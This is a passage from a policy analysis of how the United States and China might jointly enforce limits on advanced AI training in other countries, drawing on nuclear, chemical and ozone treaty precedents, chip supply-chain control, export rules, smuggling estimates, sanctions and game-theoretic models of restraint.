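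They also show members undercutting each other. Before the group existed, Canada's offer of reactors to Romania was so generous that the head of the Canadian reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978, when the guidelines were in force, France sold Romania shielded chambers for handling spent fuel, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American company was offering. Romania later used the chambers to extract a little plutonium.

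According to Gheorghe's theory, the United States and China could not build a strong cartel of AI suppliers while they compete as intensely as they do now. But she quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who writes that the United States and the Soviet Union ran the Nuclear Suppliers Group together without interruption for the rest of the Cold War. That period included the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the bitter disputes of the early 1980s. A cartel formed in a calm period may therefore survive when rivalry returns. If so, the timing of an AI agreement would matter more than how well the two countries get along on average.

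The United States later asked for the largest exception to the group's rules. Since 1992 members had agreed not to supply countries that kept some of their nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. In 2008 they exempted India, which American leaders wanted as a strategic partner and a customer for reactors. India opened its civilian facilities to inspectors but kept its weapons. It could now buy from the group's members without joining the NPT, even though its own nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a large enough country can refuse the rules and eventually be accepted on its own terms, though India had to wait 34 years after its test.

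China has kept supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan, which has no such exemption. Gheorghe reports that by 2019 the group could not agree on new members, because the United States and Russia supported India while China supported Pakistan.

### Treaties that make it costly to stay out

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires every party to destroy its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. It divides dangerous chemicals into three lists, and since 2000 it has banned parties from trading those on the second list with countries outside the convention. Many of these chemicals have some industrial use, so the ban gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify in 1997, partly to protect their exports. Nearly every country is now a party, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out despite the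 ban.

Syria joined in 2013 under a much stronger threat. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the United States prepared to bomb Syrian forces. Russia, Syria's protector, then agreed with Washington on a plan for Syria to give up its stockpile instead. This is probably the best example since the Cold War of two rival powers making a third country disarm. Inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Syria had not declared everything, and investigators found that its forces later used nerve gas again. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN-backed inquiry into who was responsible for such attacks.

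The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined trade penalties with financial aid. Its parties agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators and spray cans. They banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. China and India still objected that they would have to pay for a problem richer countries had caused, and they joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, so the parties hardly had to use the trade ban.

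The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. First, companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, so the fund had to pay only for the switch from one gas to another. A country that gave up advanced AI models could use smaller ones, but these might not do everything the larger ones could. Second, scientists can detect cheating from air samples, which would not reveal a training run. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

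### Unequal limits and unverified bans

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on its own parties. For every five tons of battleships that the United States and Britain could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy less than two each. In return for Japan's lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications to many of their Pacific possessions. Many Japanese naval officers still resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which freed it from the limits at the end of 1936.

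The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, an opinion piece from an American free-market think tank, uses this case to argue against binding limits on AI. It claims that the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan then dropped, so the treaty favoured the country willing to leave. That is partly true, but Japan left openly with two years' notice, and the treaty had spared all five navies an expensive battleship race for more than a decade. The case is more troubling for limits that would apply only to other countries. Japan had signed the treaty, which let it build three-fifths as much as the strongest navies, yet it rejected this lower rank within fifteen years. Third countries would have less say over AI limits than Japan had over the treaty, and might receive nothing in return.

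The think tank's second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. American officials suspected a violation after anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, contrary to the R Street Institute's claim that the countries that complied did not anticipate one. Without inspectors, the officials could not prove it, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

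Governments tried to add inspections in the 1990s. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied against them for fear of losing trade secrets, and the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. AI companies would have the same worry about inspectors in their data centres.

The R Street Institute concludes that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. It argues that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules, and that AI has no equivalent of the tonnage that naval treaties limited. But the computation used in a training run and the number of chips in a data centre are rough equivalents. They are imperfect measures of what a model can do, as tonnage was of a ship's fighting power. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so its failure supports including them in a treaty as much as it supports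 signing nothing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also say that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, private companies lead AI research, progress is fast and unpredictable, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

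Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful because it provides concepts such as deterrence, helps identify approaches that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would clearly fail for AI is also useful. This defence is sensible, but her selection of works favours it because she left out those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and these probably included some of its critics. Her argument suggests that nuclear history can help governments think about enforcing AI limits, but it does not show that they would succeed.

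The most important difference for joint enforcement is that the NPT let the superpowers keep their arsenals, so it is a precedent only for limits on other countries. The nearest nuclear precedent for limits on every country is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international agency. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, attribute the NPT's later success to the superpowers' vulnerability to each other, much as Nuti does. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on how restraint would benefit them all.

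The chemical and ozone treaties are more encouraging, because they bound the great powers too. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, but it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its companies could also replace CFCs, which the ozone treaty phased out. Great powers have accepted equal limits mainly on things they could do without, and neither the United States nor China sees advanced AI that way.

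The commercial value of AI would also make restraint harder for third countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could ban the sale of a few sensitive plants and leave the profitable trade in reactors open. With AI, the same chips and often the same models serve both dangerous and ordinary uses. The National Academies panel found that CoCom's list was too long for many members to enforce, which encouraged laxness. A low ceiling on training could have a similar effect, since officials would have to stop many projects they considered harmless.

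Copying is another problem with no nuclear counterpart. A country that steals a bomb design must still produce the uranium or plutonium for each weapon, whereas one that obtains a trained model's parameters needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz notes that copying could undermine agreements that rely on controlling hardware, and that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium.

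The strongest point in favour of the comparison is the small number of chip makers. According to Belfield, the goods with both civilian and military uses that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. By Gheorghe's reasoning, a buyer facing so few sellers would struggle to play them off against each other. That advantage would shrink if China stayed outside an AI supplier club and supplied AI technology to other countries, as Pakistan did with enrichment technology for Iran and North Korea from outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

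The number of chip makers could also grow, as the number of nuclear suppliers did. In the early 1950s only a few countries could sell nuclear technology, including Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden. By the time the superpowers organised the suppliers in the mid-1970s, China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had entered the market.

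## What could the two governments use against another country's AI programme?

The United States could cut most countries off from advanced AI chips without China's help. China could not do the same to any country, because its companies make relatively few AI chips and struggle to buy the memory and machines they would need to make more. It does dominate the supply of several minerals, which gives it some influence over the countries that supply the chip industry. China could also weaken a US cutoff by selling the targeted country some chips. In a joint effort, the United States would impose most of the restrictions, and China would contribute mainly by not replacing the lost supply.

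### Who controls each step of the chip supply chain

An AI chip starts as a design. Nvidia leads in chip design, followed by other American companies such as Google, Amazon and AMD, and by China's Huawei. Engineers use specialised design software, and MacroPolo, an archived research site on China's economy, lists the American company Cadence among the software's main suppliers.

Most AI chip designers send their plans to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories use light to print the processor's circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package, and the buyer installs the finished chips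 in a data centre.

Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) puts Japan's share of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings for printing circuits, above 90%, but the page is anonymous and its figures are hard to check.

The shares of chips and computing power below come from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) and *Geopolitics of AI*, both by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The gallium data come from the US Geological Survey, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). The rare earth figures come from *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar* (2025), a report in the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim.

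| Step | Who controls it | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 66% of AI computing capacity in use, late 2025 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most of the supply |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips |
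| Minerals | China | 99% of gallium (2024); about 69% of rare-earth production and 85% of processing (2025) |
| Data centres | United States | 72% of AI computing power installed since 2022, against about 10% in China |

Third countries therefore have about 18% of the AI computing power installed since 2022, and American companies own some of that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that, among the large clusters in its dataset, the American share was similar, at about 75%, but the Chinese share was higher, at 15%.

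A country that designed its own chip to avoid Nvidia would have trouble getting it made. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity.

China's control of minerals threatens an AI programme less directly. AI processors are mostly silicon, while gallium goes mainly into power electronics and radio equipment, and rare earths into magnets for motors and weapons. Losing access to these materials would hurt a country's car and arms factories long before its data centres, though that could still be enough to change its government's mind.

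China is a weak supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. China needs most of these chips at home and could not supply the whole world, but it could supply one favoured country. The equivalent of 4,000 Nvidia H100s would be enough for a training run like DeepSeek-R1's, and Huawei makes hundreds of thousands of chips a year, though each is less powerful than Nvidia's best.

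### When the supplier is also the target

Every step in the supply chain is necessary, so a single refusal is enough to deny a country a particular chip. If Nvidia won't sell to Brazil, South Korea's willingness to supply the memory makes no difference. When the target has no chip industry, the United States needs the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan mainly to stop that country from buying the equipment to build one.

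Limits would be much harder to enforce against one of the suppliers. Suppose the United States and China told South Korea to stop training large models but accepted no limits themselves. American data centres would still need Korean memory, so South Korea would be supplying parts for systems it was not allowed to build. The Netherlands and Japan would be in the same position. All three could respond by withholding their products, but they also depend on the two powers. ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in California, and Samsung and SK Hynix both have large memory factories in China.

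Limits on all countries would remove the insult, but chipmakers would still lose business. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, largely because of demand for AI chips. A halt to frontier training would probably reduce that demand. The United States and China would be asking the governments of Taiwan and South Korea to help enforce a rule that damaged their own largest companies, and might have to pay those governments to do it.

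### Taiwan

Beijing does not control Taiwan's government, but it regards the island as part of China, so it would not sign an agreement that listed Taiwan among the countries to restrain. The United States would not sign one that gave Beijing authority over the Taiwanese factories that supply nearly all American AI chips.

American export rules already treat Taiwan as separate from China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, counts Hong Kong as part of China. But a November 2026 rule lets chip designers from Taiwan and close American allies, though not Israel, qualify for easier treatment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's report *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

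The most workable arrangement would probably leave enforcement in Taiwan to the United States, which has leverage because TSMC depends on American technology, while China said nothing about the island's status. Nuclear inspections in Taiwan already work in much the same way.

Such an understanding would also have to cover the use of force. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of American policy, argues that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI using TSMC's chips. An agreement that both powers kept would weaken that motive, but it could also let Beijing justify a blockade as enforcement against a forbidden AI project on territory it claims. Both powers would suffer if a conflict closed TSMC's factories. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the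 United States, but American AI companies would lose almost all their new chips.

### How the United States has put pressure on suppliers

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials objected and shared intelligence with Dutch leaders, and in 2019 the Netherlands let the licence lapse. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of other chip-making equipment to China before its allies agreed to do the same. American companies risked losing those sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so American officials pressed both governments to adopt similar controls, and they agreed in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

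The Cairo Review describes the two allies as unwilling participants that still resist some American demands, such as limits on what their citizens may do for Chinese companies. Blocking the EUV machine took about a year, and the Dutch controls came almost a year after the American ones of October 2022. It took this long even though Washington was dealing with only two allies and a few companies, and was asking them to restrict China rather than themselves.

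The United States has a stronger tool in its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. A Taiwanese factory that makes an advanced chip on American machines therefore needs an American licence to sell it to a restricted buyer, even if the chip never enters the United States. A company that ignores the rule risks losing American machines, software and customers. When the United States applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. American law did not cover Toshiba Machine or Kongsberg in the 1980s, but a rule like this probably would have.

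Washington widened the foreign direct product rule to cover more chip-making equipment in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. The United States can therefore also bargain with the threat of its jurisdiction, since a government that imposes its own limits escapes the American ones. The version of the rule for advanced AI chips applies to every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States would need no new legal theory to use it against a third country.

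### An attempt to ration chips worldwide

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three groups. Close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most others, including Poland and Switzerland, would have faced national ceilings of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the United States had never classified the whole world in this way. The rule would also have controlled exports of some AI models' parameters.

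This was the closest any government has come to imposing limits on other countries but not on itself, and the United States tried it alone. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The episode provides little evidence about whether such limits would have worked, because companies never had to comply with most of them. It does suggest that American industry and friendly governments can defeat a scheme before it starts, and both would still have objected if China had agreed to this one.

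BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 and replaced it with narrower controls. American exporters already needed licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on to China. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt but must report their purchases.

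Suppliers also need a licence for any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their maximum speed, those chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre, if the owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

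The Commerce Department also warned that it would look for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them. The threat targets governments as well as companies, so it is the closest existing model for enforcing AI limits on third countries. In the same month, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. The timing suggests that a country that wants American chips will accept some monitoring, though Malaysia had its own reasons to know what its data centres were doing.

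Frequent changes to export rules make American threats less believable. In January 2026, for example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security eased its review of some chip sales to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). A third country that expected another reversal might wait for it rather than comply.

### China's answer

In October 2025 China adopted rules much like the foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, or goods made with Chinese mining or processing technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). China said it would review case by case any sales for the most advanced chips or for AI with military uses.

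Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Within a month, he and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended rare-earth export rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025).

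China has suspended its new rare earth controls but has not repealed them. On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also put off until 27 January a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Ordinary licensing and a ban on sales to the American military remain in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

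The American and Chinese rules together would leave companies in a third country few ways to avoid them, because most advanced electronics contain American technology, Chinese materials or both. So far the two governments have used the rules only against each other. China won a concession within weeks, which sanctions by much larger coalitions have often failed to do. But the United States won one too, and neither government gave up its rules permanently.

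### How many chips get through

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how well a refusal to sell chips would work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated sales on China's black market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody detects. Epoch AI assumes the known cases are between 10% and 80% of the total, with a central value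 of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put it at 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI also took part of its black-market model from CNAS.

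China's smugglers apparently obtained 660,000 H100s. Another government would need less than 1% of that number to build a cluster of 4,000, and one alleged scheme on Epoch AI's list involved about 10,000 chips. Smuggling enough chips for a much larger training run would be harder. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 23,000 H100s for a hundred days, and only two of the twelve alleged diversions on the list involved more chips than that. Export controls are therefore much better suited to preventing the largest training runs than to enforcing a limit as low as the draft treaty's.

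China could help curb chip smuggling by banning the sale of smuggled AI chips, which is currently legal there and which dealers can advertise openly. It could also share customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. Investigators who could compare both countries' records as shipments arrived might detect such a trade within months.

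### The other tools

Withholding chips would take time to affect a country's AI programme, because the country would keep the chips it already has. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier models 3.9 years after its release. Other measures could work faster. The table ranks the two governments' options roughly from least to most burdensome for them, though the order would depend on the target.

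| Tool | How soon it would hurt | Cost to the enforcers | One power or both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending access to AI models | Days | Low | Both, or the target switches suppliers |
| Visa and work bans | Weeks to months | Low | Either can start, but both are needed to keep experts away |
| Ending rental of computing power | Days to weeks | Low to moderate | Mainly the United States |
| Refusing to sell chips | Months to years | Moderate | Mainly the United States, if China does not fill the gap |
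| Financial and secondary sanctions | Weeks to years | High | The United States can start; a large target requires both |
| Sabotage | Unpredictable | High, with a risk of retaliation | One, if the other tolerates it |
| Military force | Days | Highest | One, if the other tolerates it |

American companies could cut off a country's access to their AI models almost at once, and several already refuse to serve China. Banks and software firms that had built products on those models would suffer, but a government laboratory with its own chips could continue training. For the cutoff to work, Chinese companies would also have to withdraw their services, and even then the country could still run open-weight models.

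Rented computing power is harder to replace. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Ending a country's rentals would immediately stop any training run it had in their data centres, but other customers would learn not to depend on American companies.

Visa bans on officials are mostly symbolic. Barring citizens from working on another country's AI programme could do more, because few people have led a large training run. The United States imposed a similar ban in October 2022, when it forbade Americans to help make advanced chips in China without a licence. If the United States and China both barred their engineers from working on a third country's programme, that country would lose its two largest sources of experienced staff, but it could still train its own people.

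Refusing to sell chips to a country costs the seller business. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing in a few years, partly because Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy from it. Most other countries buy far fewer chips than China, so refusing to sell to any one of them would cost much less.

### What sanctions usually achieve

Financial sanctions freeze a target's assets and cut its banks off from the dollar. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies that keep dealing with the target. The United States can impose both alone, and even Chinese companies respond to the threat of them. In December 2023, Washington threatened to sanction banks that financed Russia's arms industry, and many Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments. But trade between China and Russia remained far above its level before the war in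 Ukraine, and Russia kept fighting. American sanctions on a large economy do much more damage if China joins in.

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions succeed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases for the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and judged 34% at least partly successful. The rate was about half when the aim was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and around 30% for larger aims. In an earlier edition, they had counted 40 successes among 115 cases, but the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the cases and accepted only five. He argued that in many of the others, force had decided the matter or the target had never really given in.

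A demand to stop an AI programme could be modest or large, depending on why the government wanted the programme. A government that wanted a bigger model for its banks might drop the plan to keep its trade. One that saw AI as essential to its survival would behave more like the states that had already started nuclear weapons programmes, which American sanctions seldom stopped. Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions worked better against friendly countries than against hostile ones. This is somewhat encouraging for enforcement, because several of the countries best able to follow the United States and China in AI are American allies. However, none of the cases involved a limit that the United States had agreed with its allies' main rival.

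These success rates measure whether the target changed its policy. Withholding chips can work even if the target refuses to change, because it can't run a large training programme without hardware. A government that loses only money can cut other spending and continue. General research on sanctions therefore probably understates what a well-enforced chip embargo could do, and is a better guide to the effects of asset freezes and trade bans.

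### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain larger states, and they think sabotage would be relatively easy to carry out. They recommend that governments put data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war.

Secret sabotage has a serious weakness as a way to change a government's policy, because a target that does not know who attacked it, or why, cannot tell what it must do to stop the attacks. An open attack avoids that problem but makes it harder for the target's leaders to back down in public. In either case, the attacker may not know how much it has delayed the programme, because engineers and copies of models can survive the loss of a building.

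One government could use either tool alone, but the other would have to let the attack go ahead, even if it doubted the evidence or traded heavily with the target.

### A small importer and a nuclear-armed state

If a small country had no chip industry, ran its data centres on imported chips and relied on companies that rent American models, the two governments could start by threatening to cut off both the chips and the models. The threat would probably be enough, because the country would lose all its advanced AI by defying them and only some of it by complying. If it refused, its share of the world's AI computing power would shrink quickly as long as others kept building. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at the same rate, a country with 1% of it would have about 0.06%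 after three years without new chips. If the limits applied to all countries, that growth would slow or stop, and the country would lose much less by holding out.

France, India and Russia have nuclear weapons, so neither power could bomb their data centres without risking nuclear war. Serious sabotage could carry some of the same risk. Less drastic tools would work very differently in the three countries. France belongs to the European Union, which trades as a bloc and includes the Netherlands, so sanctions on France could become a dispute with the country where ASML is based. India buys most of its advanced technology abroad, but both powers want good relations with it. Russia has already lost legal access to American chips and much of its Western trade, so the United States has little more to threaten. China could threaten much more, because Russia depends on it for many goods it can no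 longer get elsewhere.

Withholding chips is the only strong measure that the two powers could use against all three without military force. It would not need the target's consent, and nuclear weapons would not help the target make chips. It would work only while training the AI that the two powers feared took tens of thousands of chips.

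## Would the United States or China break the arrangement?

Refusing to sell chips to a country works only while both powers keep refusing, so either could break the arrangement by selling them. If the limits applied to all countries, either government could also train forbidden AI secretly at home. It could have a friendly third country do the work, or obey the limits itself and let a partner ignore them.

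A secret programme at home would need thousands of chips and a skilled staff, so it would leave traces, and its discovery would probably end the agreement. A programme in a friendly country would be easier to disown, because the host would look like the culprit. The finished model would also be easy to bring home. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection could carry in under fifteen minutes.

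Failure to punish a partner is the hardest breach to prove, because a government that asks for more evidence or another month of diplomacy may be sincere. If it is stalling, the motive may be favouritism, as when the United States shielded Pakistan and China shielded North Korea, or a wish to protect negotiations with a rival. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington usually avoids confronting opponents who break agreements in order to protect the negotiations. The United States did leave a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 after accusing it of cheating. But American officials might well overlook a breach by one of China's partners to save a much larger agreement with China.

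If the limits applied only to other countries, the United States and China could train whatever AI they liked, and their main way to cheat would be failing to punish a partner country that broke them. If the limits applied to all countries, the two powers would have far more ways to cheat, because their own training would be restricted too.

### When restraint is the better choice

Katzke and Futerman think that people who expect constant cheating may be mistaking a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both players prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, and each races only if it expects the other to.

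The table shows one power's payoffs in three versions of the choice. The first version uses the numbers from Katzke and Futerman's example, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Outcome for one power | Katzke and Futerman | Modest prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| It races and so does somebody else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while somebody else races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
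| Restraint is better if the chance that nobody else races is above | 11% | 50% | No chance is high enough |

With the modest prize, if *p* is the chance that nobody else races, holding back yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 3*p* is larger than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. Katzke and Futerman's numbers give a threshold of only one in nine, which fits their claim that checks could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

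If other countries are also capable of racing, "nobody else" includes them as well as the rival. Suppose the United States is 80% confident that China will hold back, and that the risk from third countries is independent of the risk from China. Then *p*, the chance that nobody else races, is 0.8 multiplied by the chance that third countries hold back. It exceeds one half only if third countries hold back with a probability above 0.625. If that probability is only 0.6, *p* is 0.48, and racing has a slightly higher expected payoff for the United States than restraint (1.48 against 1.44), even though its confidence in China hasn't changed.

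China would make the same calculation, and each government would know that the other was making it. A forbidden project in a third country could therefore reduce the two powers' confidence in each other. If that confidence fell from 80% to 70%, the probability that third countries hold back would have to exceed 71%. Weak enforcement in third countries can thus undermine the two powers' own restraint, even if neither wanted to cheat.

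The 0.625 is also the required probability that all third countries hold back. If five of them could race and decided independently, each would have to hold back with a probability of about 0.91. Real governments would not decide independently, and if third countries tended to race only when China did, the requirement would be less strict.

The result changes if racing alone is worth 4. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so restraint would not be the better choice however much the United States trusted China or third countries. The enforcers would have to make racing alone less valuable. If the rival had a 50% chance of catching a lone racer and could then inflict a loss of 4, racing alone would again be worth 2 on average. But only the other superpower could inflict such a loss on the United States or China,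 and it would have to act before the racer's AI made punishment impossible.

Katzke and Futerman expect the prize to be small because they think even a lone racer would be in great danger. A government confident that it could control superintelligence would value the prize more. The two governments may also value it differently. If American leaders valued racing alone at 4 and Chinese leaders valued it at 2, the United States would race, and China would then race too.

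The game may exaggerate the danger of being left behind. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that advanced AI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or defend itself completely against one. A power that noticed a race in a weaker third country could also resume its own work in time. If holding back while somebody else raced were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold for restraint in the modest version would fall from one half to one third. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong.

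### Why a lasting agreement is harder to negotiate

Many scholars concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Such states have a good reason to keep their promises, because one that cheats may lose years of cooperation. In the Cold War, for example, each superpower could protect its spy satellites by threatening to shoot down the other's.

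In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepts that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but argues that it can make them harder to reach. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one of many possible versions, and they disagree about which is best. The longer the agreement will last, the more each side gains by holding out for its preferred terms.

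The longer an AI agreement would matter, the more reason the United States and China each have to hold out for better terms. Suppose one version is worth 6 a year to the United States and 4 to China, another is worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, and a year without an agreement is worth nothing to either. China can accept the American version now or hold out for a year, expecting the United States to give way. If the agreement matters for only two years, accepting brings China 8 and holding out brings 6, so China accepts. If it matters for ten years, accepting brings 40 and holding out brings 54, so China holds out. The United States can reason in the same way, and both may then hold out while their companies keep developing AI.

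Fear would make the two governments less patient. If China thought a year of continued racing would do harm worth 20, it would get only 34 by holding out in the ten-year case, so it would accept the American version. Bluffing complicates this, because each government has a reason to hide how frightened it is.

Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, so if Fearon is right, both powers would bargain hard over it. China would object to a ceiling that preserved the American lead, and the United States would object to one that let China catch up first. They would also have to agree on how to treat each other's partners. Even after signing, either could threaten to leave unless it got better terms. A short trial would be easier to negotiate, but the threat of ending it would deter less cheating.

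### Inspections that give too much away

If each government could see everything the other did with its chips, neither would need to trust the other. But states have seldom accepted monitoring of this kind. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a conflict between two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much else that the monitoring state gains a military advantage.

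Their model shows how much detection an agreement needs. Apart from a discount for later payoffs, a state will comply if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

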